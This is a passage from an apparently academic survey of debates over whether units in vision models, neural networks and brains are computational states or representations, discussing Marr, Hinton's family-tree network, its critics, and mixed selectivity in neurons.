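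The philosopher Tyler Burge instead reads Marr's theory as identifying perceptual states partly by the environment in which the visual system developed. According to Morton, Burge starts from the theory's assumption that vision evolved to exploit regularities in the world. Morton takes the argument to show that the same physical system could require different computational theories in different environments. For example, in a world where objects had fuzzy outlines and only shadows had sharp ones, the filter's zero-crossings would follow shadows, and a theory in which they were signs of object boundaries would be false.

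Egan agrees that Marr's theory relies on facts about the environment but denies that these facts help to identify the mechanism. One part of the theory recovers three-dimensional shape from motion by assuming that moving points belong to a rigid body. Shimon Ullman, who developed the idea, proved that under this assumption, three views of four points that don't lie in one plane are enough to determine their arrangement. According to Egan, the assumption is built into the mechanism only in the sense that the mechanism succeeds if the assumption is true. The same mechanism could exist in a world where objects were soft like jelly, but it would usually fail there, and an organism that relied on it might not survive long.

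Part of this dispute is about how much of Marr's work counts as the theory. Marr wanted the top level of a theory of vision to cover "what is being computed and why", a phrase quoted in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*. The "what" might be the Laplacian of a Gaussian. The "why" has to mention object boundaries, because without them there is no reason to take second derivatives of brightness. *A Clearer Vision* objects that Egan judges computational psychology by its account of algorithms, and that explanations at Marr's top level depend on content. Egan can reply that the ecological component covers the "why" by stating correlations between filter outputs and object boundaries. Both sides then accept the same facts about brightness and boundaries, but disagree over whether stating those facts amounts to saying what the filter's outputs represent.

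### Does the scene select the function?

In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir accepts that computational theories mention physical states and mathematical values, not edges or tables. But he argues that content about the world determines which mathematical function the system computes. His evidence is again a gate that counts as AND or OR depending on what its voltages stand for.

This is awkward for Egan, who wants the computation to be a real feature of the mechanism and content about the world to be only a gloss. If the gloss determines which function is computed, the computation is partly a gloss too. Egan could follow Dewhurst and others in leaving AND and OR out of the theory, but Shagrir points out that mathematical content would then be a gloss as well.

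This problem affects Marr's filter less than it affects a gate. Swapping 0 and 1 turns AND into OR, but the filter still computes second differences if we read its voltages as darkness instead of light. The row might then become 50, 50, 50, 10, 10, 10, whose second differences are 0, −40, 40, 0.

Other changes in how we read the voltages do alter the function. Suppose three neighbouring voltages are 1, 2 and 3, so the filter gives 1 − 2 × 2 + 3 = 0. If the sensor responds to the logarithm of the light, the voltages stand for intensities of 10, 100 and 1,000. If we read the output in the same way, 0 stands for 1, and the circuit has multiplied the outer two intensities and divided by the square of the middle one, which gives 10 × 1,000 / 100² = 1. Which of these two functions the circuit computes depends on how much light each voltage stands for. So content does seem to matter here, as Shagrir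 says, but it need only be about light at a point, not about tables or walls.

Shagrir's earlier paper, *Why we view the brain as a computer* (2006), explains why anyone would tie computation to content. Equations describe brains, stomachs and washing machines, but of these we call only the brain a computer. In his view, we call something a computer when we want to explain a task that we describe in terms of content, and the explanation works because mathematical relations among the signals match those among the things they represent. In edge detection, subtracting one voltage from another is useful because the difference matches a difference between two amounts of light. Egan would put this match in the ecological component, whereas Shagrir makes it part of what identifies the computation.

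Noam Chomsky goes further than Egan. According to Egan, he considers phrases such as "representing an edge" loose talk. He thinks that theories of vision need no notion of what an internal structure is about, and that such structures differ only in their roles in processing. Egan objects that this makes far too many things representations, since intelligent systems have many kinds of internal states that mediate between input and output. But someone who only wanted a theory of computational states could accept that objection and drop the word "representation", because the filtered values would still be steps in a computation.

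*Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, a defence of the book *The Idealized Mind*, doubts that even the mathematics belongs to the visual system. It says that the Laplacian of a Gaussian belongs to the scientist's model, and that Egan confuses the model with the system itself. Egan answers that the model is true of the visual system if the system has the properties the model describes. Finding out whether neurons have those properties requires measurement, whereas the weights of a filter in a computer program can be read directly.

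### Curvature from shading

Egan says that a mathematical description helps us understand a device because we already know functions such as vector subtraction or the Laplacian of a Gaussian. Marr and Hildreth chose their filter, so they could describe it. But training may produce units whose function nobody chose, and a researcher then has to work out what they do.

Neuroscientists have long faced this problem with brain cells. They usually look for a cell's receptive field, the inputs that make it respond. In 1962 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that many cells in a cat's visual cortex respond better to bars of light and to boundaries between light and dark than to spots. Many people inferred that these cells detect the boundaries of objects. Churchland and Sejnowski (1990), in *Neural Representation and Neural Computation*, find this puzzling, because boundaries take up little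 of a typical image while most cells in the visual cortex prefer bars and slits at a particular angle. If the cells only detected boundaries, most of them would provide no useful information most of the time. The shaded surfaces between boundaries also partially activate them, so perhaps the brain gets information from those responses.

Lehky and Sejnowski (1988), in *Network model of shape-from-shading*, trained a small network to find the curvature of surfaces from shaded images. At each point, a surface has a direction in which it curves most and, at right angles to it, a direction in which it curves least. A drinking glass, for instance, curves around its side and is straight from top to bottom. The task is difficult because shading also depends on where the light comes from and how much of it the surface reflects.

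In the network Churchland and Sejnowski describe, the training images showed simple bowl-shaped and dome-shaped surfaces. The input units responded to light in the centre of a small patch and darkness around it, or the reverse, much like cells on the route from the eye to the cortex. The weights in Marr's filter follow roughly the same pattern, so the network started from nearly the same signals that Marr and Hildreth used to find edges. The output units jointly gave the amounts of curvature and the direction in which the surface curved most. A layer of hidden units connected the inputs to the outputs, and training adjusted the connections until the outputs were right whatever the direction of the light.

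After training, the hidden units had receptive fields surprisingly similar to those of cortical cells called edge or bar detectors, though nobody had built this in. A neuroscientist who recorded from these units without knowing about the training would probably have concluded that the network detects edges, but the units helped it work out curvature.

The output units are an even clearer example, because the researchers had decided in advance that these units would represent curvature. When the researchers tested them with bars of light, the units responded like another known type of cortical cell, which is sensitive to where a bar ends. Someone who tested such a unit only with bars could therefore mistake it for a bar detector.

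Lehky and Sejnowski concluded that one also has to look at what a unit drives. They called a unit's connections to later units its "projective field". Churchland and Sejnowski think one needs this information to interpret the unit's role in the computation. The researchers could examine the projective field directly in a small network, but in a brain they would have to infer it from the next stage of processing.

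The network shows that the receptive fields of cells in a cat's cortex are compatible with detecting curvature, but this doesn't show that the cells do detect it. Churchland and Sejnowski suggest testing the idea with images of curved surfaces. Shading certainly contains the information needed, since the model in *Curvature Fields from Shading Fields* also computes a measure of curvature from it, separately for each small patch of an image. Churchland and Sejnowski describe the hidden units together as an intermediate transformation on the way to curvature, without needing to say what each one stands for.

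This is in some tension with Egan's swap. Egan holds that if a component is a self-contained module, even the rest of the creature's internal workings are irrelevant to which computation it performs. Churchland and Sejnowski think that a unit's role depends on what it drives. Suppose we copied the hidden units into a network that used them to outline objects. Each unit would still turn the same inputs into the same activation, so its computation in Egan's sense would be unchanged, but it would contribute differently to the network's task. Both descriptions are useful, and people who disagree about what the unit "computes" may simply have different descriptions in mind.

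### Measuring what a unit contributes

In a deep network, a unit's effects pass through many layers before they reach the output, so they are hard to determine from its outgoing weights alone. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) measures a unit's contribution, which combines its receptive field with its projective field. In the simplest version, the contribution is the unit's activation multiplied by the rate at which the output changes as the activation rises. If the activation is 0.9 and the output rises at a rate of 2, the contribution is 1.8; if the output falls at the same rate, the contribution is −1.8. The paper's main analysis uses a steadier method, which adds up the effects as the input changes gradually from a neutral baseline to the real image, so that the contributions in a layer sum to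 the change in the output.

They applied this to ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes, using 50,000 images. A channel is a group of units that apply the same weights at different places in the image. In every layer they examined, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were. The units in this network can't have negative activations, but their contributions can be negative, so a very active unit may lower the score of the class in question. A list of the images that activate the unit most would not show this.

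Melander and colleagues then looked for groups of channels that tend to contribute together. These groups matched the network's classes better than groups based on activations, especially in the middle layers. This is partly expected, because the measure of contribution already includes the route to a class score. Their ablations are stronger evidence. Removing 2 percent of the channels, chosen from the groups that best matched the class "black widow", made the network much worse at recognizing black widow spiders but barely changed its accuracy on other classes. Across the thousand classes, they could stop the network recognizing a class by removing fewer channels when they chose them by contribution rather than by activation.

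A unit's contribution can be near zero because the unit has little effect on anything later in the network, or because it has large effects that cancel. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these cases by measuring every path, or chain of connected units from the input to the output. At each point as the input changes from the baseline to the real image, a path's effect is the product of the rates of change along it. The path's contribution is the sum of these effects. The contributions of all the paths through a unit add up exactly to the unit's contribution.

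A network with three hidden layers of 128 units learned to recognize handwritten digits. Images of a 3 strongly activated one unit in the first hidden layer, yet that unit added almost nothing to the network's score for 3. From that unit, 128 × 128 = 16,384 paths lead through the next two layers to the score. Many of these paths had sizeable effects, but those that raised the score and those that lowered it nearly cancelled out. The opposing effects were about as large as in cases where the unit had a large net effect on another digit's score.

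Liu and colleagues call such a unit "silent", but later units clearly respond to it, so it is a good candidate for a computational state on the mechanistic view. Harding's test of use gives a less clear answer. An experimenter who removed the information in this unit and checked only the score for the digit 3 might find little change and conclude that the network doesn't use it, while checking other digits could give a different result. The middle digit of the Gray code could mislead someone in a similar way, because it affects the decoded intensity in every case but those effects cancel on average. Liu and colleagues calculated contributions by comparing each image with an input of all zeros, and another baseline could give different numbers.

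Cancellation can also be the purpose of a circuit. Liu and colleagues note that the retina sharpens edges by having excitation and inhibition cancel where the light is even, which leaves a signal near the edges. The filter applied to the row of grey levels works the same way. At the second point it computes 10 − 20 + 10 = 0. All three inputs affect this result, and zero is the correct output for a point with no edge.

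## Hinton's family-tree network and its unnameable hidden units

Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network to answer questions about family relationships. A few of its hidden units have everyday meanings, like nationality, but most have no meaning that anyone has stated. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986), Hinton presented the network as evidence that learning can produce sensible ways of representing people. Within two years, two critics were using it to argue that intelligent behaviour may need no recognizable features such as nationality.

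### Two families and 104 facts

The network learned about two invented families, one English and one Italian, each with twelve members in three generations. The two family trees have the same shape, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. Twelve relationships connect the members: father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew and niece. This gives 104 facts, counting a question with two right answers, such as who Colin's aunts are, as one. The network receives a person and a relationship and has to produce whoever completes the fact.

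| Layer | Units | Labels in Hinton's paper |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 24 for the person, 12 for the relationship | one person or relationship each |
| Second | 6 for the person, 6 for the relationship | three person units and one relationship unit |
| Third | 12 | none |
| Fourth | 6 | none |
| Output | 24 | one person each |

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call a representation local when each thing has its own unit, as each person does in the input and output layers here. Local inputs don't indicate which people are alike, because Colin's input is no more like his sister's than like any Italian's. Only six units then carry the information about which of the 24 people the question is about, so each has to help represent many people.

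Each unit in this network turns the weighted sum of its inputs, x, into an activation between 0 and 1 using the fixed function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Training uses back-propagation to change each weight w in proportion to −∂E/∂w, where the error E is half the sum of the squared differences between actual and desired outputs. A hidden unit has no desired value of its own, so its effect on the error is calculated from the units it feeds: ∂E/∂yᵢ = Σⱼ (∂E/∂xⱼ) wⱼᵢ, where yᵢ is the hidden unit's activation, xⱼ is the total input to a later unit and wⱼᵢ is the weight between them. This procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the error, whether or not a person could say what the resulting hidden units stand for.

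Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts, going through them 1,500 times. After training, it gave every right answer in the training set an activation above 0.8 and every wrong one an activation below 0.2. He then tested it on the other four facts, and repeated the whole procedure from different random weights. One network got all four right and the other got three. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) mentions only a perfect score. Four facts is a very small test, but seven right answers out of eight is far more than guessing among 24 people would give. The networks also could not have succeeded by simply associating people with answers, because the person in each test question had appeared in training only with other answers, never with the right one.

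### The units Hinton could name

Hinton interpreted the six person units by looking at the weights they receive from the 24 input units. Unit 1 mainly separates English people from Italians, a difference that has little effect on most of the other units. Unit 2 encodes the person's generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle one. Unit 6 encodes the branch of the family. None of these features appears in the facts, which contain only names and relationships.

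To Hinton's initial surprise, none of the six units encodes the first person's sex. He thought the likely reason was that the network doesn't need this information, because each of the twelve relationships already determines the sex of the answer. One of the six relationship units only predicts the answer's sex. If Hinton had included "spouse", which can refer to either sex, encoding the first person's sex would have been more useful.

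Features like these explain how the network could answer new questions. Suppose the question is who Penelope's husband is. Penelope is English, in the oldest generation and in the left branch of the tree. A husband is male and, in these families, belongs to the same generation as his wife. Only Christopher fits. Hinton calls each such step a micro-inference. For example, "old" and "has-husband" together imply "the answer is old". A micro-inference is useful because it applies to many facts.

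The labels come from incoming weights alone, and Hinton didn't ablate the units. But the training procedure provides some indirect evidence that the network uses them. It shrank each weight by 0.2 percent after every adjustment, so a weight that did nothing to reduce the error would have ended up at about 5 percent of its original size. The large weights that remain must have helped reduce the error.

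Hinton also suggests a way to avoid "awkward questions" about whether the network really understands what "old" means. We can list the people who turn a unit on. Each unit divides the people into two groups, and in a good set of units, these divisions make the regularities of the family easy to express. This description works equally well for a unit that nobody can name.

### An invented name for every unit

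In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the engineer Stuart Dreyfus ask whether intelligent behaviour requires a theory of the world, made up of basic features and rules about them. They think most Western philosophers, and the AI researchers who followed them, assumed that it does. Hinton's network might seem to support this assumption, since it learned the features of nationality and generation without being given them.

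The Dreyfuses say that most units in Hinton's network cannot be interpreted, and that even the named ones correspond only roughly to human features, because other features also affect their activity. They point out that people built the domain of family relationships out of features such as generation, so we would most expect a network to learn those features here. Yet in calculations with Hinton's model, the network seemed to learn the facts from some random starting weights without any obvious use of these features. The Dreyfuses don't say how often this happened, but if it happens at all, a network can give the right answers without a nationality unit.

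Their claim that most units can't be interpreted is stronger than anything in Hinton's paper, which labels only four of the thirty hidden units. A more patient researcher might have been able to say what some of the others represented.

The Dreyfuses do allow that every unit can be interpreted in one very limited sense. If a network's units are either on or off, each unit in the first hidden layer turns on for some set of input patterns. We can invent a name for that set, such as "blick", and call the unit a blick detector. We can then describe each unit in the next layer by the combinations of blicks and other invented features that turn it on, and so on up to the output. If we treat a person unit in Hinton's network as simply on or off, any of 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, sets of people might turn it on, and English has words for very few of these sets.

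But if we teach the network one more fact, which it had been getting wrong, some weights have to change, so the set of patterns that turns on a unit may change too. For example, a unit might have weights of 2, 2 and 1 on three inputs and turn on when the total is above 2.5. It detects that at least two of the inputs are on. If further training lowers the last weight to 0.4, the unit turns on only when the first two inputs are both on, so "blick" has changed its meaning. The Dreyfuses conclude that the word never named a stable feature of the domain, and that one couldn't base a theory of the domain on such features.

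This argument seems right about invented names. A label made up to fit whatever a unit does, such as "sentence on which this unit runs high" in the BERT example, is no evidence that the unit stands for anything.

The step from change to instability is weaker. Learning a fact that the network gets wrong must change something, but the only unit whose set of patterns changes could be an output unit. A fact that the network already gets right need not change anything, so the better a network generalizes, the fewer new facts will change its units. A change also doesn't show that a unit picked out nothing real before. Hinton compares the network's learning to the way scientists arrive at terms such as "acid". An early definition helps them state laws, and apparent exceptions then lead them to refine it.

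Even if the Dreyfuses are right about theories, their argument doesn't show that the units aren't computational states. Once training stops, each unit has a fixed response to every input and a fixed effect on later units. A programmer can change what a variable does by editing the program, but the variable was part of a computation before the edit.

It is harder to answer their point that, when a network gives an unexpected output, we can say either that it has generalized wrongly or that it was following a different definition all along. We can check the outputs of Hinton's network against the family tree, so the one wrong answer in the second run really was wrong. But we can't use the tree to check a blick detector, because whatever turns that unit on counts as a blick.

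### Features below everyday concepts

Connectionism was the 1980s name for modelling the mind with neural networks. Smolensky's *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) gives a more positive account of units without everyday names. He hypothesises that everyday concepts correspond to patterns of activity over many units, and that each unit takes part in many such patterns. In his view, individual units correspond to finer features, at what he calls the subconceptual level, rather than having meanings like those of words.

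His example is a network that Rumelhart and McClelland trained to turn English verbs into the past tense. People describe this task using words such as "go" and "went". The network uses many features such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness", which concern how a speaker produces neighbouring sounds. That description is clumsy, but a phonetician can understand it. So a unit can be below the level of everyday concepts and still have content that we can name.

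Researchers took the features in the past-tense network from existing linguistic theory. Smolensky admits that there is no general answer yet to the question of which features units represent. He hopes that studying what hidden units learn will help provide one.

In the family-tree network, Colin corresponds to a pattern over six units, and nationality is one of the finer features that make up the pattern. Nationality is an everyday concept, so "subconceptual" has to be relative to the task. The facts in this task are about people and relationships, and nationality is below that level.

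Smolensky also claims that a complete, formal and precise description of such a system is generally possible only at the level of the units. A description in terms of concepts will be incomplete, informal or approximate. For instance, we might predict the network's answers better by saying it has learned that English wives have English husbands, but this doesn't explain why one right answer has an activation of 0.85 and another 0.95.

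### Computing with one thing and representing with another

Smolensky still expects units to correspond to features of some kind, but Chalmers doesn't think they need to. He distinguishes computational tokens, the smallest items that a system manipulates, from representations, the items that carry meaning. In a traditional AI program, these are the same. In the programming language LISP, for example, a basic symbol, or atom, named ELEPHANT is both a computational token and the representation of elephants. Chalmers calls a system subsymbolic if it computes at a lower level than it represents, as a network with distributed representations does.

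The distinction between symbolic and subsymbolic models doesn't depend on the kind of machine. A network with one unit for each concept counts as symbolic, and an ordinary computer can run a subsymbolic model. Hinton's network combines the two. At the input, the network computes with individual units, and one of them stands for Colin. In the next layer, it still computes with individual units, but Colin is represented by a pattern of activity across several of them.

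One could object that ordinary programs also compute at a lower level than they represent. A computer might store the atom ELEPHANT as eight bits, none of which stands for anything by itself. Chalmers replies that the eight bits always move together as a chunk, and that they are an arbitrary label that any other eight bits could replace. In a network, each active unit in a pattern has its own causal role, so replacing the pattern with another would radically change what the network does.

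If a programmer consistently replaced the code for ELEPHANT with an unused one, the program would give the same results. But if we swapped the outgoing weights of Colin's input unit with those of his grandfather Christopher's, the network would answer questions about Colin by naming Christopher's relatives. To correct this without swapping the weights back, we would have to change weights in later layers, which the network also uses for the other 22 people. Chalmers makes the same point about a network's patterns for "elephant" and "dog".

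Chalmers's claim that individual units carry no meaning seems too strong for unit 1, which arguably represents nationality if the network uses it to tell English people from Italians. But the distinction doesn't require every unit to lack content, since unit 1 could represent nationality while unit 3, which Hinton doesn't name, represents nothing.

Chalmers doesn't show that the pattern really represents Colin, though. In drawing the distinction, he treats a representation as whatever we interpret as having meaning, and leaves open whether it has meaning apart from our interpretation.

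### Regions of activation space

Chalmers gives no reason to say that something in the hidden layer has content, and the philosopher Nicholas Shea tries to supply one. In *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (2003), Shea argues that researchers have often mistakenly looked for content in individual units. They assume that each unit stands for some small feature and that the content of a pattern combines the contents of its units. This produces long "either this or that" contents, which usually differ between networks that do the same job.

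Shea looks at the layer as a whole. If it has six units, their activations for each input can be treated as the coordinates of a point in six-dimensional space. After training, these points often fall into clusters. Shea proposes that content belongs to the clusters.

A two-unit example shows the advantage of looking at clusters instead of single units. Suppose a trained network gives the oldest generation activations near (0.9, 0.9), the middle generation (0.1, 0.9) and the youngest (0.9, 0.1). The first unit is high for the oldest and youngest generations, and the second is high for the oldest and middle generations. Neither pairing is a natural category, but the three clusters correspond to the three generations. Another network might put these clusters in different places, and its units would then need different awkward descriptions. This might also explain the Dreyfuses' calculations,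 because a network with no generation unit might still have generation clusters, although nobody has shown that theirs did.

Shea says that clusters matter to how the network works because nearby points send similar inputs to the next layer, which therefore responds to them similarly. Very large weights could magnify small differences, but closeness is generally a good guide to whether the network will process two inputs in the same way.

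On Shea's account, a cluster's content is the task-relevant property that its training examples share and that distinguishes them from examples in other clusters. One of Shea's examples is NETtalk, a network from 1987 whose outputs stand for speech sounds. Its hidden layer broadly separated vowels from consonants, although nobody had trained it to.

This is called "content" because it explains success on new cases. If a new input falls into a cluster because it shares the relevant property with the training examples there, we can see why the network gets it right. The account also allows for error, because a new input may fall into the cluster without having the property. The account excludes "blick", but it doesn't require the shared property to have a short name.

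Clusters may also be more stable than the sets in the Dreyfuses' argument. One more training example can push a borderline pattern across a unit's threshold, but a small shift in a point usually leaves it in the same cluster. This stability isn't guaranteed, and Shea's theory assigns no content to a network whose points don't form clusters. Shea (2007), in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, also argues that we need to specify which items carry content before deciding whether networks have representations.

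The bolder version of the 2003 proposal lets us ignore the exact activations within a cluster, much as engineers ignore small differences in voltage. This conflicts with Chalmers, because the activity of single units then looks like mere implementation. But Shea concedes that we need a finer level of description if later layers respond to differences within a cluster. If the clusters in Hinton's network are generations, its later layers must respond to such differences, because Arthur and James are both English men of the middle generation but have different wives.

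### Is the network only an implementation?

Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argue in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that networks may only be machinery for running a symbolic system. They think networks lack representations with meaningful parts. They don't object to features finer than everyday concepts, which they point out were already common in traditional theories of speech and vision.

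When a symbolic machine writes "A&B", the expression contains "A", and the machine can obtain "A" by a rule that applies to any expression of that form. A network might have one node labeled "A&B" that excites another labeled "A", but the first node has no part that means A, and the labels don't affect how the network runs. Spreading the first node over many units doesn't give it a part that means A, on this view, because the units are only parts of its physical realization and aren't representations themselves.

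They consider such structure essential because thoughts come in related groups. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. This is easy to explain if a system builds both thoughts from the same parts.

The family-tree network does badly by this standard. It uses one set of units for Colin when he is the person in the question and another when he is the answer, and nothing in the network marks the two sets as standing for the same person. Hinton recognizes this problem and suggests a shared representation of each person, with a mechanism to translate between it and the different roles, but this network has no such mechanism. The network can also fill in only the last term of a fact. Hinton would have preferred one that could fill in any missing term, but it would have been larger and slower to train.

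Chalmers replies that distributed representations have more internal structure than symbols. Hinton's network represents similar people with similar patterns, whereas the atomic symbol ELEPHANT is no more like the symbol for another animal than like the symbol for a chair. He also cites results, including his own, that he takes to show that networks can handle the kind of structure Fodor and Pylyshyn want.

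Chalmers accepts that a network could turn out to merely implement a symbolic computation. He says we can rule this out only if what the network does can't be redescribed as symbolic computation at a higher level. If such a redescription exists, we should adopt it and treat the activity of the units as an implementation detail. Smolensky adds that a symbolic program written to simulate the network doesn't count as such a redescription, because its symbols would stand for activations and weights, not for people and relationships.

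Ordinary rules about families would reproduce all 104 facts. But on all four test questions, Hinton's network also slightly activated the right person's counterpart in the other family. The rules don't explain this extra activity, which occurs because an English person and their Italian counterpart have very similar patterns across the units. Fodor and Pylyshyn could treat it as a minor fault in the implementation, and four questions are too few to show whether they would be right.

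Chalmers's condition also doesn't decide whether the units are computational states. When a computer adds two binary numbers, its circuits handle each column separately, so these bits have their own causal roles, unlike the bits of ELEPHANT. We can also describe the whole process exactly, as adding two numbers. By Chalmers's condition, what happens to the bits is then only implementation, but the carry from one column to the next is still a step in a computation. If someone found an exact symbolic description of Hinton's network, the network would no longer count as subsymbolic, but its hidden units could still be computational states, as the carry is.

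## Conjunctive units in the brain and in trained networks

A conjunctive unit responds to a combination of conditions but to none of them alone. A simple case is the carry in binary addition. When a computer adds two binary digits, it carries a 1 only if both digits are 1. Brains and trained networks contain many units that respond to combinations, most of which are much harder to describe than "both digits are 1".

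### What a product adds

Besides the carry, the adder writes down the XOR of the two digits a and b, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. No weighted sum ua + vb + c can compute this. Two 0s must give 0, so c is 0. A single 1 must give 1, so u and v are both 1. But then two 1s give 2, and the right answer is 0.

Applying a threshold to the sum doesn't solve the problem. The sum would have to be above the threshold for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), but not for (0, 0) and (1, 1). The two sums in each pair add up to u + v + 2c, but the totals couldn't be equal if both sums in the first pair were above the threshold and neither sum in the second pair was.

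Adding a unit that computes a × b solves the problem, because XOR = a + b − 2ab. Two 1s now give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The last step is still a weighted sum, and changing its weights lets us compute other tasks from the same activations.

| Task | Weighted sum |
|---|---|
| Exactly one is 1 | a + b − 2ab |
| At least one is 1 | a + b − ab |
| a is 1 and b is 0 | a − ab |
| Both or neither are 1 | 1 − a − b + 2ab |

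This makes new tasks easy to learn, because a unit that takes such a sum, called a linear readout, only has to adjust a few weights. There are 16 ways to assign a 0 or a 1 to each of the four combinations of a and b. A readout with a threshold can learn 14 of them from a and b alone, and all 16 if it also receives ab. With four separate inputs, it can learn only 1,882 of the 65,536 possible tasks, but it can learn all of them if it also receives all the products of those inputs. This requires many more units as inputs are added, since ten inputs already have 1,013 different products.

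The extra unit doesn't have to compute the product ab. For example, a ReLU unit h with a weight of 2 on a and −1 on b has an activation of 2 for a alone, 1 for both, and 0 otherwise. Nobody would design this unit to stand for anything, but the readout can use it to compute XOR as −3a + b + 2h, just as well as it could use ab. This works because the unit's response to both inputs together (1) differs from the sum of its responses to each alone (2 + 0). A unit that computed 2a + b would also respond to both inputs, but the readout could already get that sum from a and b.

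Neuroscientists say that a neuron has mixed selectivity if it responds to several variables. The mixing is linear if the response is a weighted sum of those variables, such as 2a + b, and nonlinear otherwise, such as ab and h.

### Monkeys remembering pictures

The best-known evidence that brains use nonlinear mixing comes from Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*. They analysed recordings of 237 neurons in the prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain important for planning and short-term memory. On each trial, a monkey saw two pictures in sequence and had to remember them in order. In some blocks of trials, it then saw another pair and had to indicate whether the pair was the same. In other blocks, it saw three pictures and had to look at the two it remembered in their original order. The two pictures in a pair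 were always different and came from a set of four, which gave 12 ordered pairs and, with two kinds of test, 24 conditions.

Many of the neurons responded in ways that were hard to summarize. A neuron might fire for one picture only if it came second, and only before one kind of test. To find out whether such responses were informative, Rigotti and colleagues removed each neuron's simple selectivity by adding noise to its responses so that, for example, its average firing was the same before both kinds of test. A decoder that read many neurons together could still identify the kind of test, and did better the more neurons it had. The same was true for identifying the pictures.

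Like the middle digit of the Gray code, a neuron can help distinguish two conditions even when its average activity is the same in both. Suppose a neuron fires more before a recognition test than before a recall test if the first picture was a flower, and the reverse if it was a car, so that its averages for the two tests are equal. Anyone who can tell from other neurons what the first picture was can then work out the test from this neuron's firing.

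Rigotti and colleagues also measured how varied the responses were across the whole population, using dimensionality as the measure. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex*, a review that discusses these recordings, explains dimensionality as the smallest number of coordinates that can specify all the response patterns. Two patterns that are multiples of each other lie on a line, so they have one dimension. The number of ways a linear readout can sort the conditions into two groups grows exponentially with the dimensionality. For 24 conditions, there are at most 2²⁴ such groupings, or about 16.8 million. The dimensionality of the recorded responses was close to the maximum, far above what neurons with simple or linear selectivity could provide.

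The dimensionality fell on trials where the monkeys made mistakes. The decoder could still identify the pictures about as well as on correct trials, so the monkeys apparently hadn't just forgotten them. The fall was in the nonlinear part of the responses. This fits the idea that the monkeys needed the mixing to act on what they remembered, but doesn't prove it, because nobody manipulated the mixing and a lapse of attention might have caused both the errors and the fall.

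### Is the mixing there for a purpose?

Kira, Safaai and colleagues (2023), in *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, have since tested mice on an XOR task. The mice ran along a virtual corridor with black or white walls. After a delay of about a second, the corridor split into a black arm and a white arm, and the mouse got a reward for choosing the colour it had seen earlier. The mouse therefore had to turn right if either the earlier walls were black or the black arm was on the left, but not both. After two to four months of training, the mice chose correctly about 90 percent of the time.

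Kira and colleagues found neurons in mice that combined the remembered colour with the current view, even in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of visual processing. This mixing appeared as the mice learned the task. Together, the neurons predicted the mice's choices accurately before correct turns but not before wrong ones.

It is important that the mixing appeared with learning, because mixing can also arise without it. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* describes a model network of 1,000 units with fixed random connections. Across 30 simulations, 99.9 percent of its units showed mixed selectivity, although no training had shaped them. So an experimenter who finds mixed neurons in a brain has learned very little about what they are for. But *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity* (Lindsay, Rigotti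 and colleagues, 2014) compared models with random connections to recordings from monkeys and found that the models only partly explained the mixing in the data. According to *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, random wiring would also take many more neurons than necessary to cover the higher-order combinations, and learning rules of the kind found in the cortex reduce the number.

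How common mixed neurons are depends on the brain region and how they are measured. Dang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal*, found more of them in the prefrontal cortex of macaques than in the parietal cortex. *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex* reports that a single variable best explained 48 percent of neurons and the other 52 percent were mixed. According to the same study, little should be read into such figures, because task design and noise in the neurons affect them.

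Lorenzo Posani, Stefano Fusi and colleagues conducted the broadest survey so far, analysing more than 14,000 units from 43 regions of the mouse cortex. An abstract published by CEA, the French research agency, reports that neurons within a region rarely fell into distinct groups by response, except in primary sensory areas. Elsewhere the responses were very diverse, which allowed linear readouts to tell conditions apart. In the Zuckerman Institute's announcement (2026), Fusi says that neuroscientists spent decades "discarding all neurons whose responses could not be understood".

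Diversity can also prevent generalization. If every combination of conditions produces its own unrelated pattern, a readout trained on some combinations will not work on new ones. Prefrontal neurons seem to avoid this problem by changing the code as a decision develops. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* reports that neurons first carried the numbers mixed with details such as their order. Later, the decision "same" or "different" appeared in a simpler form that had few dimensions and generalized to new pairs of numbers.

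Part of the remaining disagreement may be only about words. The poster *Clarifying and reconciling different perspectives on the structure of the neural code* (Khosla, Benna and colleagues, 2026) attributes apparently contradictory findings partly to inconsistently defined terms. Its contributors include Fusi and the vision scientist Nancy Kanwisher.

### Features and combinations in the visual cortex

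A common view is that early visual areas detect simple features and later ones detect combinations. Cowell, Leger and Serences (2017), in *Feature-coding transitions to conjunction-coding with progression through human visual cortex*, tested this by scanning the brains of eight people while they looked at 16 artificial objects. Each object combined four features, each with two versions: the outline and the fineness of the pattern on the left side, and the same two on the right.

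For each brain area, Cowell and colleagues trained four classifiers to identify the separate features and one to identify the whole object. If an area carries information only about separate features, the object classifier should do no better than the four feature classifiers combined. For example, if each feature classifier is right 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, all four are right 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴). An area where the object classifier does better than the combined feature classifiers has information about how the features are combined.

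Early visual areas carried more information about features than about combinations, while parts of the inferotemporal and parietal cortex showed the opposite. The difference seems to be a matter of degree, since Cowell and colleagues cite several studies that found that early areas also code simple combinations, such as colour with form. Because a scanner measures the pooled activity of many neurons, these results can't show that any one neuron is a conjunctive unit.

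### Removing selective units from trained networks

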